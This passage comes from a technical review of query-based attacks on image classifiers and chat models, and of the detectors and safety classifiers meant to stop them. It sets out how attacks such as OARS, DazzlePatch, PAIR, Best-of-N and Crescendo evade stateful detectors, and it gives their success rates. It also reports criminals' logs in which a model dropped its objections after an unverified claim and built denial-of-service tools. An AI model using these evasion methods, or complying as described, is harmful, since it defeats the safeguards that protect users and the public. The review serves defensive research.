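Feng and colleagues didn't need OARS against the per-account detector, where tuning the distances would have used up an account for every collision. Instead, they sent the same picture repeatedly from one account until the detector reacted, then sent it from a second account. If the second account got an answer, the service was keeping a separate store for each account, and an attacker could spread an ordinary attack over several accounts. Including this check, Square Attack took an average of 67 queries and two accounts, and HopSkipJump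 took 1,063 queries and 21 accounts.

OARS needs more queries than an attack on an undefended classifier, but the extra ones cost little. Feng and colleagues estimate that they add $1 to $18 per adversarial example, at the usual price of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. Targeted HopSkipJump on ImageNet was the most expensive. For NES on CIFAR-10, the number of queries rose from about 900 to 1,540, which adds less than a dollar. The attacker also needs about 1,000 queries to choose suitable starting ranges, but only once for each dataset.

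The low query count undermines Blacklight's three-year estimate, which assumed that an attacker waits for a reset after each rejection. An attacker using OARS can learn from the rejection and send the next query immediately.

### Attempts to repair the detectors

A defender could count less similar pictures as collisions. Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, which meant two pictures collided if they shared more than about 15 of their 50 hash values, down from 25. This more than quadrupled the false positive rate, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. OARS adjusted to the new threshold by spacing its queries farther apart.

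They also changed the length of Blacklight's segments and the size of its rounding step, keeping the false positive rate at its original 0.2 percent. Each of the six attacks still succeeded at least 80 percent of the time with every combination. Replacing the fingerprint with an established perceptual hash helped no more than this, as the NES version succeeded on 99 percent of pictures with PHash and 96 percent with Facebook's PDQ.

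When Blacklight and PIHA run together, a query must pass both. But OARS relies only on whether the service rejects a query, so it adapts to the pair as it would to a single detector. Against the pair, Square Attack succeeded on 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, QEBA on 91 percent, and SurFree, the least successful attack, on 63 percent. Two detectors also produce more false alarms than one.

All these repairs still let the attacker see which queries fail. Returning random labels would hide this, but Feng and colleagues doubted that it would work and did not test it. A related approach is to answer every query but distort the scores. A service can add some defenses of this kind without changing its model. *Dashed Line Defense* reports that adaptive attacks bypass even the best earlier one, and proposes another.

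### A small test on text

The text version of Blacklight had stopped TextFooler, an attack that changes a text classifier's output by replacing words with synonyms. TextFooler first removes words one at a time to see which matter most, then tries substitutes for those, so its queries are nearly identical. Feng and colleagues repeated the test on 100 examples with BERT, a widely used language model, as the classifier. Blacklight cut the attack's success rate from 100 percent to zero.

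They then adapted OARS to text. They measured the distance between two texts as the number of small edits needed to turn one into the other, and the attack used Blacklight's rejections to tune that distance. The success rate rose to 78 percent, and the attack changed an average of 20 percent of the words.

The result suggests that the leak isn't specific to images, since a text detector also reveals where its threshold lies. But changing a fifth of the words may alter how a review reads, and Feng and colleagues called the test preliminary. They also reported no query count for it, so it's unclear whether the attack would need as few queries on text as on images.

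### Detectors built to withstand OARS

Several later detectors stopped OARS in their designers' tests. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) still compared pictures but used a better encoder. The researchers tuned CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. Half of the training score came from ordinary changes such as crops, and half from copies altered with a white-box attack on the encoder. The encoder learned to give copies of a photograph similar encodings even when someone was trying to make them look different.

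AdvQDet compares each query with earlier queries from all users. When it finds a match, it returns the stored answer to the earlier query instead of a rejection. The attacker gets no new information about the classifier, although identical scores for two different pictures could still reveal the match. Comparing a query with a million stored encodings took 2.6 milliseconds on a graphics card.

In tests on five datasets, AdvQDet detected seven ordinary attacks after 2.66 queries on average, and none succeeded. The OARS versions of six attacks also had a 0 percent success rate. Ali and colleagues later explained why OARS fails here. In their run of 700 queries per picture, only the first three escaped detection, and OARS used those three to tune itself. OARS searches for the smallest distance that escapes detection, which can't work when the detector catches every distance OARS tries.

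Park and colleagues looked at how queries change from one to the next. Their detector, GWAD, subtracts each picture from the next one and measures the cosine of the angle between consecutive changes:

delta similarity = cos(x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂)

Suppose HopSkipJump estimates a gradient with the queries x + δu₁, x + δu₂ and x + δu₃, where each u is a random direction of length one. The changes between consecutive queries are δ(u₂ − u₁) and δ(u₃ − u₂). Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so the dot product of these changes is about −δ². Each change has length of about δ√2, so the cosine between them is about −δ² / 2δ² = −0.5. A similar calculation gives about −0.71 for NES, which sends queries in opposite pairs, x + δu and x − δu.

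The noise size δ cancels out, so the cosine stays the same even if OARS spaces its queries farther apart. Harmless sequences give widely scattered values, while each attack produces one or more sharp peaks. GWAD collects the last 256 values in a histogram and passes it to a small neural network trained on the patterns of six attacks.

The OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and that of Square Attack succeeded 5 percent of the time. GWAD also raised fewer false alarms than the older detectors. On aerial infrared images, its false positive rate was 1.3 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for Blacklight. On consecutive film frames, it was still 18 percent, compared with 25 percent for Blacklight and 26 percent for PIHA.

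*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes QPA, a detector that links each query to similar earlier ones in a graph, which gives it more evidence than a single close match. A statistical filter removes most harmless queries, and a neural network then classifies the remaining graph by its shape. Lee and colleagues' detector uses a check for drifting scores to remove false alarms, so it can flag less similar pictures than Blacklight does, which makes it harder for OARS to avoid detection. They also keep the random choices in their similarity check hidden, and report that the detector withstands OARS.

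### Attackers who know the defense

Stopping OARS is a weaker test than stopping an attacker who knows the defense, because OARS predates these detectors and assumes nothing about them. *Adversarial Markov Games* (2023) argues that tests with attackers who don't adapt are inherently flawed. Its attacks use reinforcement learning to adjust both the search and the evasion as the defense responds.

Park and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how GWAD works and inserted harmless pictures between the attack queries to disturb the pattern of changes. Detection remained perfect up to 1.5 harmless pictures per attack query, fell to about 80 percent at two, and was almost zero at ten. The extra pictures increase the total number of queries, but only in proportion to how many are inserted. At 2.5 per attack query, one label-only attack needed 7,095 queries instead of 2,221.

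They responded with a screener that compares the outlines in each picture with those in the last 100 queries and discards pictures that match none of them. This removed the harmless pictures and restored detection to more than 99 percent, even when there were ten harmless pictures for each attack query. The repaired detector still depends on similarity, so an attacker might try to disguise the attack queries so that the screener discards them too.

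Wang and colleagues tested AdvQDet against two attackers. One knew that it was based on CLIP but not how it had been tuned, and the other knew every detail of the detector. Both altered their pictures to fool the encoder while attacking the classifier. AdvQDet still detected both within five queries, and the fully informed attacker's attack also took about 100 times as many queries to converge. This is a stronger test than OARS, but Wang and colleagues followed the similarity scores for only the first 50 queries and gave no success rates for these attackers.

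*Query Provenance Analysis* also reports tests with two adaptive strategies. These tests did not prepare QPA for a change in how the attack was measured. In June 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues, based mainly at Birmingham City University, retested GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They gave the attacker the classifier's scores.

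The ordinary Square Attack evaded GWAD. With changes of up to 0.05 per input value, it succeeded on more than 99 percent of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and GWAD flagged only 0.7 percent of the queries. Square Attack was not among the six attacks on which Park and colleagues trained the detector. They had tested its adaptive version, OARS, but that version was easier to detect because it changes several squares at once, and Ali and colleagues found that GWAD detects changes to several squares better than changes to one.

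Most of the successful images at 0.05 exceeded Park and colleagues' limit on total change. At 0.01, nearly all the successful ones stayed within it, and the success rate was still 63.8 percent. Ali and colleagues filled GWAD's 256-query window before starting, which favored the detector because in practice many Square Attacks would finish before the window was full.

QPA's designers had measured most attacks by Euclidean distance. Under that measure, Square Attack succeeded on only 1 percent of ImageNet pictures. When Ali and colleagues instead limited the largest change to any input value, it succeeded on 32.5 percent. QPA flagged 98 percent of the queries, but the attack converged so quickly that the few unflagged ones were enough.

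AdvQDet was harder to break. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 4.5 percent of pictures, each time with its first query, which no detector of repeated queries could have stopped. Ali and colleagues therefore designed an attack called DazzlePatch. In every query, it surrounds the middle of the photograph, typically 160 by 160 pixels out of 224 by 224, with the edges of a different photograph. Square Attack alters only the middle. At the end, the attacker restores the original edges, so the finished picture differs from the original only by the permitted amount.

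The new edges hide the resemblance between queries, but they also affect the classifier's answer, so restoring the original edges could bring back the correct label. DazzlePatch therefore keeps raising the wrong label's score after the classifier's first mistake, which increased the success rate of a single run from 13.5 to 21 percent. The edges must also come from real photographs. When they were random noise instead, AdvQDet flagged 99.6 percent of queries, and the success rate was 5 percent.

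DazzlePatch is a form of query blinding, the approach that failed against the per-account detector in 2019. It works better here because it replaces about half the picture with new content but leaves the part under attack unchanged.

Ali and colleagues also let the attacker restart with new random choices after the service cleared its store. The table shows their results on 200 ImageNet pictures, with 700 queries per run. The last column includes later runs with the limit raised to 0.07 and then 0.09.

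| Detector and attack | Queries flagged, first run | Success, first run at 0.05 | Success, all runs at 0.05 | Success, all runs up to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA, Square Attack with 150 squares | 17% | 59.5% | 67.5% (5 runs) | 96.0% (15 runs) |
| QPA, DazzlePatch | 3% | 34.5% | 54.5% (5 runs) | 87.5% (15 runs) |
| AdvQDet, Square Attack with 170 squares | 99.7% | 14.0% | 24.5% (10 runs) | 49.0% (22 runs) |
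| AdvQDet, DazzlePatch | 41% | 21.0% | 39.0% (10 runs) | 75.5% (22 runs) |

The 75.5 percent is less damaging to AdvQDet than it seems, because its designers allowed changes of at most 0.05. Under that limit, the attack still failed on more than 60 percent of pictures after ten runs. If the service clears its store once a day, 22 runs take about three weeks. But the 0 percent success rate that Wang and colleagues reported was wrong even for a single run by an attacker who knew what to change.

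AdvQDet's ability to recognize altered copies of an image also makes it confuse different objects that look alike. Its designers had not reported a false positive rate. Ali and colleagues found that, at the threshold the designers chose for German traffic signs, it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of stop signs but 73 percent of signs for a speed limit of 80. Among ImageNet photographs, the rates were 6 percent for lemons and 58 percent for great white sharks. Because AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored answer to another picture, an honest user could receive the label of a different sign.

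### Cropping the picture at random

Ali and colleagues then combined AdvQDet with random resized cropping, in which the service cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it. Cropping removes some of the borrowed edges, so the queries look more alike to the detector. It also makes the classifier's outputs less predictable, which slows the search. DazzlePatch's success rate after 22 runs fell from 75.5 to 49 percent. After ten runs at the original limit of 0.05, it fell from 39 to 21.5 percent.

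Ali and colleagues also tested an attacker who adjusted to the cropping by keeping a smaller central area of 130 by 130 pixels, averaging the scores over more borrowed edges and sending up to 5,000 queries per picture. With seven times as many queries, a single run at 0.05 then succeeded on 17 percent of pictures instead of 11 percent. The researchers did not report how the cropping affects false positives, which were already AdvQDet's main weakness with ordinary users.

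## Attacks on chat models, counted in queries and turns

Someone attacking a chat model can reword a request completely between queries, whereas an image attacker's queries all resemble one picture. Some attacks that reword the request have needed only a few dozen queries. Other attacks repeat a request thousands of times or work toward it gradually within one conversation.

### Rewriting, repeating and escalating

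*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attack that uses a second language model as the attacker. Before writing each new attempt, the attacker model reads the target's previous reply and a judge program's verdict on whether that reply was harmful. Each attempt starts a new conversation with the target. With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 48 of 100 requests, and the successes took 23.7 queries on average. Including the 90 queries used on each failed request, PAIR needed about 120 queries per success.

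On Vicuna, an open model, PAIR succeeded 88 percent of the time, averaging 10 queries per success. GCG, a gradient attack that needs the model's weights, succeeded 56 percent of the time on the same model with a fixed budget of about 256,000 queries. But PAIR succeeded on only 4 percent of requests against Llama 2 and on none against Claude 2. PAIR's successful prompts also transferred to other models. Those it found on GPT-4 worked on Gemini 44 percent of the time. Gemini's log would contain only the finished prompt, not the queries used to develop it.

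Best-of-N sends random variations of one request, without adapting them to the replies, until a reply counts as harmful or the budget runs out. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and checked the apparent successes by hand. With 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 89 percent of requests to GPT-4o and 78 percent of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 41 percent with 100 tries and 0.6 percent with a single unaltered request.

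With 500 tries, varying the request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending it unchanged, depending on the model. When Hughes and colleagues resent a variation that had worked, it worked again only about 20 percent of the time. A defender who replays a suspicious message from the log will therefore usually see a harmless reply, even if the original reply was harmful.

In Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan introduced in 2024, the attacker starts with a harmless conversation and moves toward the forbidden request, choosing each message based on the previous reply. *M2S* (2025) cites a 2024 test by Li and colleagues in which human attackers, working over several turns, succeeded on more than 70 percent of HarmBench requests. Automated single-turn attacks had single-digit success rates against strong defenses. The two kinds of attack differed both in the number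 of turns and in whether a person or a program carried them out. The human attacks also took much more time and expertise.

| Attack | Feedback it uses | Queries per request | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | The full reply and a judge's verdict | At most 90 | Dozens of conversations with one purpose and different wording |
| Best-of-N | Whether the reply was harmful | Up to 10,000 | Up to thousands of variations on one message |
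| Crescendo | Each reply in the conversation | 10 to 50 at most in a 2026 test | A few conversations that begin harmlessly |

Best-of-N sends many slight variations of one prompt, much as an image attack does with one image, so a detector of near-copies could flag them. A detector would have to compare the content of the requests, rather than their wording, to connect PAIR's attempts.

### What repetition alone achieves

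If each independent try succeeds with probability p, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that refuses a request 98 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of complying at least once in 100 independent tries.

The formula applies to a single request. If p is an average over requests that vary in difficulty, the formula gives too high a success rate for repeated tries. Suppose half of all requests succeed 4 percent of the time and the other half never do, so that the average is 2 percent. After 100 tries, the attack has succeeded on about 49 percent of requests, not the 87 percent the formula gives. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show the same effect. If every request had been equally difficult, a success rate of 41 percent after 100 tries would imply p of about 0.5 percent, and practically every request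 would have succeeded by 10,000 tries, but the measured rate was 78 percent.

To predict the risk from a large number of tries, a defender therefore has to estimate how much p varies between requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modeled this variation with a Beta distribution. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

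In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) assigns each request a barrier E, defined so that an average try succeeds with probability e^(−E). He finds that the barriers roughly follow a bell curve. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, they had a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. These values give the following chances of at least one success.

| Request | One try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
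|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation easier than the middle | 7.1% | 52% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| In the middle | 1.2% | 12% | 71% | Nearly 100% |
| One standard deviation harder | 0.2% | 2% | 19% | 88% |

A limit of ten tries would protect the middle request fairly well and the easy one badly. The table shows the pattern better than it shows the risk from any real attacker. In most of the experiments, Biroli added noise inside the model, which requires access to the weights, and chose the noise level so that a typical try succeeded 1 to 5 percent of the time.

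Biroli disagrees with Hughes and colleagues about what happens at very large numbers of tries. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve with a fixed exponent, to results at 1,000 tries and used it to predict those at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 points for text. In Biroli's model, the exponent changes as the number of tries increases, so a power law fitted to a small number of tries becomes less reliable the further it is extended.

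### How a conversation differs from a series of images

An image classifier applies the same function to every query, so the tenth picture gets the label it would have got if it had come first. A chat model's answer depends on what came before. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the reply at turn t as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

where M is the model, q_t is the new message and H_{t−1} is the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. Each turn therefore changes the thing the attacker is attacking. A partial answer may make the next request seem like a natural continuation, while a refusal stays in the conversation and may make the model more wary. Turns of one conversation are not independent tries, and the repetition formula doesn't apply to them.

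Some multi-turn attacks avoid the lasting effect of a refusal by going back to an earlier turn and sending a different message. A service that stores whole conversations would then have several with the same opening and different endings, which is closer to the repetition used to detect attacks on image classifiers.

The replies also carry much more information than labels. A label chosen from a thousand carries at most ten bits, but a written reply can show which part of a request triggered a refusal, and may contain part of the forbidden answer. An attacker facing a separate safety classifier may learn only whether it blocked the message. But an image attacker knows immediately whether the label has changed, while an attack program on a chat model has to judge whether the reply is really harmful. Chao and colleagues compared possible judges with the majority view of three experts. The judge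 they chose for PAIR missed 47 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 7 percent of the other replies as jailbreaks. A program with such a judge may send many more queries after it has succeeded.

### Do extra turns help more than extra tries?

Multi-turn attacks often have higher success rates than single-turn ones, but they also send more messages. Extra turns may help mainly because each one is another chance to succeed.

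*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86 percent of the time within five turns and 35 percent of the time with one. The paper attributes the difference to gradual steering and to defenses that weaken as the conversation goes on. But if each try had an independent 35 percent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88 percent of the time, so repetition could account for the whole gain. Repetition would account for less if some requests were much harder than others. In the extreme case, where 35 percent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, extra tries would add nothing.

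*MultiBreak* (2026) offers evidence that using several turns has an effect of its own. It compares single-turn prompts with conversations of two to six turns that have the same harmful aims, allows one attempt at each, and finds that the conversations expose more weaknesses. Some messages in the conversations look benign alone and become effective only in context. However, an attempt at a six-turn conversation uses six queries, while a single-turn attempt uses one. A separate program wrote the single-turn prompts, so the difference may also partly reflect prompt quality.

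Zhang and colleagues tested how much multi-turn attacks depend on their budgets. They ran five attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests, first with up to 50 messages to the target per request and then with at most 10. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree the attack had worked. These are the success rates on GPT-5.

| Attack | Own judge, up to 50 | Own judge, up to 10 | Three judges, up to 50 | Three judges, up to 10 |
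|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |

For three of the attacks, the smaller budget cut the success rate by a third or more under either rule, so their success depended heavily on the number of attempts. Crescendo gained almost nothing from the larger budget. For some attacks, the choice of judge mattered even more. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate fell from 71.1 to 12.0 percent on the same conversations, which makes it hard to compare success rates from papers that use different judges. Success also depended on the target model. Under the strict rule with 10 messages, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3 percent of requests to GPT-4o, an older model, and 18.3 percent of those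 to GPT-5.

Repeating whole conversations also helped. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's message writer several times with the same general plan and some randomness, and it eventually did about as well as XTeaming's, which followed a different prepared plan in each run. An attack combining parts of the two beat both on 19 of 21 models. Chao and colleagues also had PAIR start over often, dividing its 90 queries into 30 separate searches of three attempts each.

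All this suggests that multi-turn attacks owe much of their advantage to the number of attempts, though probably not all of it. A decisive test would give two attackers the same prompt writer, judge and number of messages, and vary only whether the target remembers earlier messages.

The right defense depends on why extra turns help an attacker. If they mostly serve as extra tries, limiting or linking attempts will help against both kinds of attack. If they help by building up context gradually, a service has to judge where a conversation is heading, because counting attempts will miss an attack that succeeds in its first conversation.

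### Defenses that judge the whole conversation

*CoopGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that follows a conversation from turn to turn and tries to give an attacker little useful feedback. It uses four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One scores how suspicious the conversation is and can stall with vague answers. Another writes decoys that seem helpful but contain nothing harmful. A third keeps a log and summarizes the evidence, and the fourth combines their findings and chooses the response.

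The suspicion score at turn t is

S_t = σ(F(x_t) + λF(x_{t−1}) + λ²F(x_{t−2}) + …)

where F(x) rates one message, λ is a number below one that makes older messages count less, and σ squeezes the total into a fixed range. Suppose λ is 0.5 and three messages in a row get ratings of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The total at the third is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2, whereas the same message after two harmless ones would have a total of 0.8.

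Attackers defeated the image detectors by learning from each rejection. Decoys address this weakness because an attacker who receives a plausible but useless answer may not realize that the defense has reacted. However, an honest user whom the system mistakes for an attacker may not realize it either.

Li and colleagues tested CoopGuard on 5,200 messages based on 100 harmful requests. For each request, the messages start with the plain request, then reword it, and then use known types of jailbreak. The table compares the attack success rate against CoopGuard with the rate against the best of five other defenses.

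| Model | CoopGuard | Best other defense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0% | 6.8% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, CoopGuard's lead of 0.2 points over the next-best defense is smaller than the reported uncertainty in either figure, and on DeepSeek-V3 the lead is only 0.8 points. The best other defenses were GoalPriority, which tells the model to put safety first, and Self-Reminder, which adds safety reminders, so most of the protection was available without CoopGuard's four agents. CoopGuard's decoys worked as intended in about a third of the multi-turn tests. Ordinary users got somewhat less complete answers. The average completeness rating fell by 0.8 points on each model, for example from 8.36 to 7.56 on GPT-5.

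A longer version from August, *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), gives the same success rates but describes the agents as built on GPT-5, not GPT-4 as in the April version. One description is presumably wrong. The longer version also states that the defense targets repeated attempts within a conversation, each harmful on its own, and not gradual attacks such as Crescendo. The suspicion score would do little against gradual attacks, because with λ = 0.5 a long series of messages rated 0.02 never raises it above 0.04. The agent that reads the log might still detect the direction of the conversation.

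CoopGuard, which Li and colleagues call stateful, keeps a history only within a single conversation, so an attacker can avoid that history by opening a new one. PAIR opens a new conversation for every attempt, and in a separate test it succeeded against CoopGuard on 5 to 16 percent of requests, depending on the model. The main test used prewritten messages, so it couldn't measure how an attacker would respond after learning to recognize decoys.

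### Scoring attacks by their cost

A success on the first query and one on the ninetieth count equally toward an attack success rate. Two proposals from 2026 are intended to correct this.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, subtract a penalty for additional calls to the target, because each call gives the service another chance to notice the attack. A successful attack scores

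1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the most allowed. A success halfway through the budget scores 0.95, one at the very end scores 0.8, and a failure scores zero. The average over all requests replaces the ordinary success rate.

In tests of PAIR with 20 steps, the penalty lowered the success rate from 60 to 48 percent on one small open model, from 31 to 24.8 percent on another and from 17 to 13.6 percent on a third. Each rate fell by exactly one fifth because PAIR used its full budget every time, so every success received the maximum penalty. The new score therefore added no information about which model was harder to attack. The maximum penalty of 0.2 is also arbitrary, and it lets even the slowest success keep most of its credit.

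Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (*Risk Under Pressure*, 2026) measure how much computation an attack requires. A model with N parameters uses about 2NL arithmetic operations to process L tokens, and they add up these operations for the target, the attacker's own model and the judge. They plot the attack's success rate against this total and report how much computation it needs to reach a 50 percent success rate.

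Measuring the computation an attack needs can separate models that look alike by success rate. A low-computation attack using ready-made templates succeeded within ten steps on 99 percent of requests to a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 94 percent of requests to one with seven billion. Reaching 50 percent success took 8.2 trillion operations on the small model and 22.8 trillion on the large one. Within a single model, the computation needed varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm, so an average can hide a category that is easy to attack.

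But part of the difference comes from size alone, since every reply from a larger model takes more computing. GCG needed 20 times as much computing to reach 50 percent on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so most of that increase would have occurred even if both attacks had taken the same number of steps. On a commercial service, the attacker pays the listed price rather than the cost of the target's computing, and may care more about losing an account.

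The effect of closing accounts can be large. Suppose each try succeeds 2 percent of the time and each failure has a 5 percent chance of closing the account. If an attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 29 percent

compared with 87 percent for 100 tries without closures. With ten accounts, however, the chance rises to 1 − 0.71¹⁰, or 97 percent. A useful measure of cost would include the price of an account and the chance of losing it, as Debenedetti and colleagues' formula for image attacks does.

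### What real attackers' logs contain

*Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) suggests that many attackers don't need to search for an attack that works. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected records left by criminals and other hackers who used AI coding tools. It found no sophisticated techniques for getting past safeguards, and an unsupported assurance that the work was permitted was usually enough. In one case, a model dropped its objections to a bulk-mail operation after a single unverified claim. Some users also split risky work across sessions. A monitor that counts refusals or near-identical messages would find little in such logs.

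Some users argued for longer. One was building tools for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model objected repeatedly while the user kept trying to persuade it. Another user argued at length with a model that refused to help attack a messaging app, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. Being able to switch models limits how many queries a sensible attacker will send to a well-defended service, at least for tasks that a less capable model can do.

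Talos describes cases, not rates, so we can't use its study to estimate how common long searches are. The sample also favors careless people. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed the records online by accident. Someone who runs thousands of automated queries through many accounts may be better at hiding the evidence, and may not use a coding tool that keeps such logs.

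The timing of the refusals is a more immediate problem for defenders. The model had already built the basic version of the denial-of-service tools when it began refusing, so a monitor that waited for repeated refusals would have reacted too late.

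## How deployed chat services combine classifiers, bans and repairs

A chat model may start refusing only after it has done the harmful work, so Anthropic and OpenAI also run safety classifiers that can stop a reply partway through. Anthropic has published the most about its design, Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced in January 2025 and followed in January 2026 with a version that needs much less compute. Both versions mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company can also close accounts, check identities, slow its answers and repair weaknesses once someone finds them.

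### Training a filter from written rules

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what a classifier should allow and block. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, turned such a list into training data. A language model without safety training wrote harmless and harmful requests in every category and answered them. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They added a pool of ordinary harmless requests and trained a language model to tell harmful from harmless. They can cover a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data, without collecting examples by hand.

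The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Users expect to see a reply as the model writes it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Its training minimizes

L = λ × L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over every token t

where y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. If the estimates for a harmful reply are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 after three tokens, the penalties are 2.3, 0.9 and 0.1, so the classifier gains most by recognizing the harm earlier.

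When the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the reply, but it can't take back what the user has already read. The stop can also come late, as it did during the first red-teaming program, when a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

In an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They used 23.7 percent more computing and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry.

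### A cheaper successor

A harmful reply can look harmless to a classifier that checks it without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced their two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates each reply in context. This took 50 percent more compute than the old pair, so they added a first stage in which a lighter classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they only lead to a second check.

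Suppose a check by the better classifier costs 1. The first-stage classifier cost about a third as much and passed on about 10 percent of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. More than three quarters of the cost was now in the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues replaced that stage with a linear probe, which uses numbers the chat model has already computed. For every token, the model produces a long list of internal values a_t, called activations, and the probe calculates

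p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ converts the total into a probability. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. The probe passes on 5.5 percent of traffic, so the total cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, or one eighth.

One odd token could set off a probe by mistake, so during training Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2 each, the average is −1.4, which is below zero and so still counts as harmless. When the probe passes an exchange to the second classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

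The table compares the versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious flaws found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
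| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The paper's table, which uses the same unit for both figures, shows that refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent. The larger drop that the paper emphasizes, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, compares a count of conversations with a count of queries.

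The evidence that the new system is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it has a lower cost. At the old design's rate of flaws, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 flaws on average, so even if the new system were no better, there would be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The red-teamers also had different questions and rewards in some of the tests.

OpenAI also uses two stages, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks a message's topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. A topic filter sends many innocent biology questions to the second stage, but it doesn't have to recognize an attack. *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that OpenAI activated its safeguards for high biological and chemical capability when it launched an agent in July 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety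 training, blocking and monitoring as separate layers.

An outside test in late 2026 showed why the layers should be separate. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests with the classifiers off. With the full safeguards on, the system refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all even without the classifiers.

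### Red-teaming results that are easy to confuse

Anthropic has reported two large tests of the 2025 design, which involved similar numbers of hours but had different outcomes. The table also includes the test of the 2026 system.

| Test | What people attacked | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bug bounty, reported January 2025 | A prototype with ten forbidden questions | 183 active people, about 4,720 hours | None |
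| Public challenge, February 3–10, 2025 | A demonstration with eight forbidden questions | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | One |
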